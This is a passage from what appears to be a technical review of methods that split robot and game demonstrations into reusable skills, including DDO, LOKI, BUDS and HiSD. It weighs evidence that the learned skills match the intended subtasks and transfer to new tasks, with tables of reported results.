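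No agent used the surgical options to learn anything, and no expert labelled the Atari games, so the two results don't show that the options that transferred were the ones that matched the intended subtasks. When Jiang and colleagues measured both transfer and matching on the grid, their version of DDO transferred well on three objects even though its boundary F1 was only 0.35.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method recovered subtasks in simulated drives along two routes that cross twice. The method split every drive into three parts, one before, one between and one after the crossings. Their definition of a subtask requires separate options where the routes cross. If the recordings had covered only one route, a single option could have been enough, even though the drives along that route would have been the same. So the cuts depend partly on which other recordings the researchers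 included.

Qiu and colleagues' agent outperformed three rival methods on new kitchen tasks of four and five manipulations, but the gain is hard to interpret because the methods differ in more than how they divide tasks into skills. The researchers point out that one rival trains up to five networks at once, and they credit their own method with more stable training, which could explain some of the gain. A better test for their burner recordings would ask for the top burner alone and fail any agent that turned on the bottom one. This would distinguish agents that learned one skill for both burners from agents that learned a skill for each.

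LOKI compares its cuts with the true subtasks in plots, without giving a score. The plots show fairly good agreement, but the method requires all recordings of the same task to have the same sequence of skills, so it imposes some of the consistency across recordings. If an operator divided the task differently in one recording, the result would not show it.

LOKI's comparison with other methods measures how well each predicts the demonstrator's next action, not how quickly an agent learns. Lower error is better:

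| Method | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Copying without skills | 2.09 |
| LOKI, with a label for each skill | 6.94 |
| LOKI, with a richer description of each skill | 7.76 |
| OPAL | 10.6 |
| DADS | 12.9 |

LOKI had a lower prediction error than the two other skill-based methods, but the agent without skills had by far the lowest. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether skills are useful. According to the paper's text, the richer descriptions gave a lower error than the labels, but its table shows the opposite. The abstract claims high success rates and a solution to a new task, but the paper gives no success rate to support either claim.

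### Changing only the cuts

BUDS comes closest to isolating the effect of the cuts. It splits each recorded demonstration into ten-step blocks and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring blocks with the most similar camera and joint-sensor data. It then groups similar pieces from different demonstrations and trains a skill on each group. A controller learns from the demonstrations which skill to use when.

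The researchers compared it with a policy that copied the demonstrations without skills, and with a version that differed only in using an older cutting method. The table shows success rates in simulation.

| Task | No skills | Older cutting method | BUDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a cube with a tool | 54.0% | 36.8% | 58.6% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer | 47.8% | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| Cook and serve a dish | 24.4% | 23.4% | 72.0% |

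Better cuts tripled the success rate on the cooking task, and the older cuts were worse than having no skills at all on the cube task, so the placement of cuts clearly matters. But the older method often cut similar recordings in different places, so the comparison shows that consistent cuts help, but not that the operators' own cuts would help most.

The researchers describe the cooking task as six subtasks, and BUDS did best with six skills. The equal counts suggest, but don't show, that the skills match the subtasks.

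| Number of skills | Success on the cooking task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 24.2% |
| 6 | 72.0% |
| 9 | 60.6% |
| 11 | 44.6% |

They attribute the peak at six skills to a trade-off in which too few skills have to cover too many situations, while too many leave each skill with little data. That trade-off would produce a peak somewhere even if the operators had no subtasks. They also didn't report results for four, five, seven or eight skills, so the true peak may not be at six. They used the best-performing number in their main experiments, so it isn't independent evidence that the skills match the subtasks.

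To test reuse, the researchers trained skills on two starting set-ups of each kitchen task, then trained only a new controller on demonstrations of a third set-up. The robot succeeded in 59%, 55% and 28% of attempts on the three tasks. The researchers attribute the 28% result to a longer sequence of subtasks, which gave errors more chances to build up. The test did not include a rival method of cutting up the demonstrations or a policy without skills, so it is unclear how much the BUDS cuts contributed to reuse.

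The operators demonstrated all three set-ups, which require different combinations of subtasks, so the recordings may show what they did when part of the task was already done. If they left out exactly the segments that BUDS had identified, that would be direct, though modest, evidence that the learned skills match the intended subtasks. The researchers named the skills themselves, but they could also have asked the operators for their steps, since collecting the demonstrations took less than half an hour per task.

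### Match and transfer on the same tasks

Harvey and colleagues compared HiSD with the reference hierarchy and with two other methods, CompILE (by Kipf and colleagues) and OMPN. The three learned methods ranked in the same order on overlap with the labels as on transfer. On recordings of the stone pickaxe task with a fixed order of steps, average overlap was 66% for HiSD, 45% for CompILE and 30% for OMPN, and the ranking was the same when the steps varied. On the new wooden pickaxe task, HiSD's agent nearly reached the maximum reward, CompILE's reached about 0.7 out of 1, and OMPN's struggled to learn.

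This supports a link between match and transfer, but it rests on three methods that also differ in other ways. Harvey and colleagues suggest that OMPN's agent struggled because its hierarchy gave it too many actions to choose from, which would slow learning regardless of where the skill boundaries fell. The agent with HiSD's full hierarchy also learned faster than an agent with only HiSD's smallest skills. A control that grouped those small skills at random would test whether the particular grouping mattered or only the longer actions.

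The tie between HiSD and the reference hierarchy also depended on the amount of data. The agents learned to carry out each skill by copying recordings with labelled actions. HiSD's hierarchy averaged a reward of 0.94 with 250 recordings and matched the reference with 350 or more. Testing with fewer recordings might therefore separate the two better than testing with more.

Using a stone sword as the transfer task might also help, because it needs one piece of wood and one of stone, just as a stone pickaxe does. If a library had merged collecting the stone with making the pickaxe, its agent would use up the stone on the wrong tool and should be slow to learn to make the sword. If the library had kept the two skills separate, the agent could reuse the collecting skill at once. The Craftax demonstrator is a planning program, so the researchers could also rerun it with a tree or a rock removed.

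### Demonstrators with no subtasks, and with known ones

Two experiments with DDO used demonstrators whose plans the researchers knew. In the first, Fox and colleagues placed an agent in four rooms, where it earned a reward for each apple it reached. The demonstrator was a program that had calculated the best move from every position, and so had no subtasks. DDO still found readable options. At the lower level, two moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms and two moved it from side to side. At the higher level, each option took it to a particular room. With these options, a new agent earned about as much after 1,000 episodes as an agent without them did after 5,000. A researcher who judged by readability and transfer would have wrongly concluded that the demonstrator had room-by-room subtasks.

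Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018) tried the reverse in *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning from Hierarchy Aware Policies*. They hand-wrote options for an expert program, let it learn to use them, and ran DDO on its recordings. The options DDO found did not look much like the expert's. The same happened when the expert was an earlier agent using options DDO had found.

DDO nevertheless copied the hierarchical expert better than it had copied experts without options. The agent's expected reward fell short of the expert's by 0.014 with the hierarchical expert, and by between 0.198 and 0.468 on four grids with ordinary experts. The expert's options may have made its behaviour easier to imitate without making the options themselves easier to recover. The evidence is limited, because Deshpande and colleagues judged the similarity from drawings of the options and gave no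 score.

Their options also transferred badly. In a four-room grid, an agent learned faster without them, the opposite of what Fox and colleagues found. Most of the options lasted only one or two steps, so they added choices without saving many decisions. The two teams used different learning algorithms and probably different versions of DDO, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Running both sets of options under both learning algorithms would show which one does.
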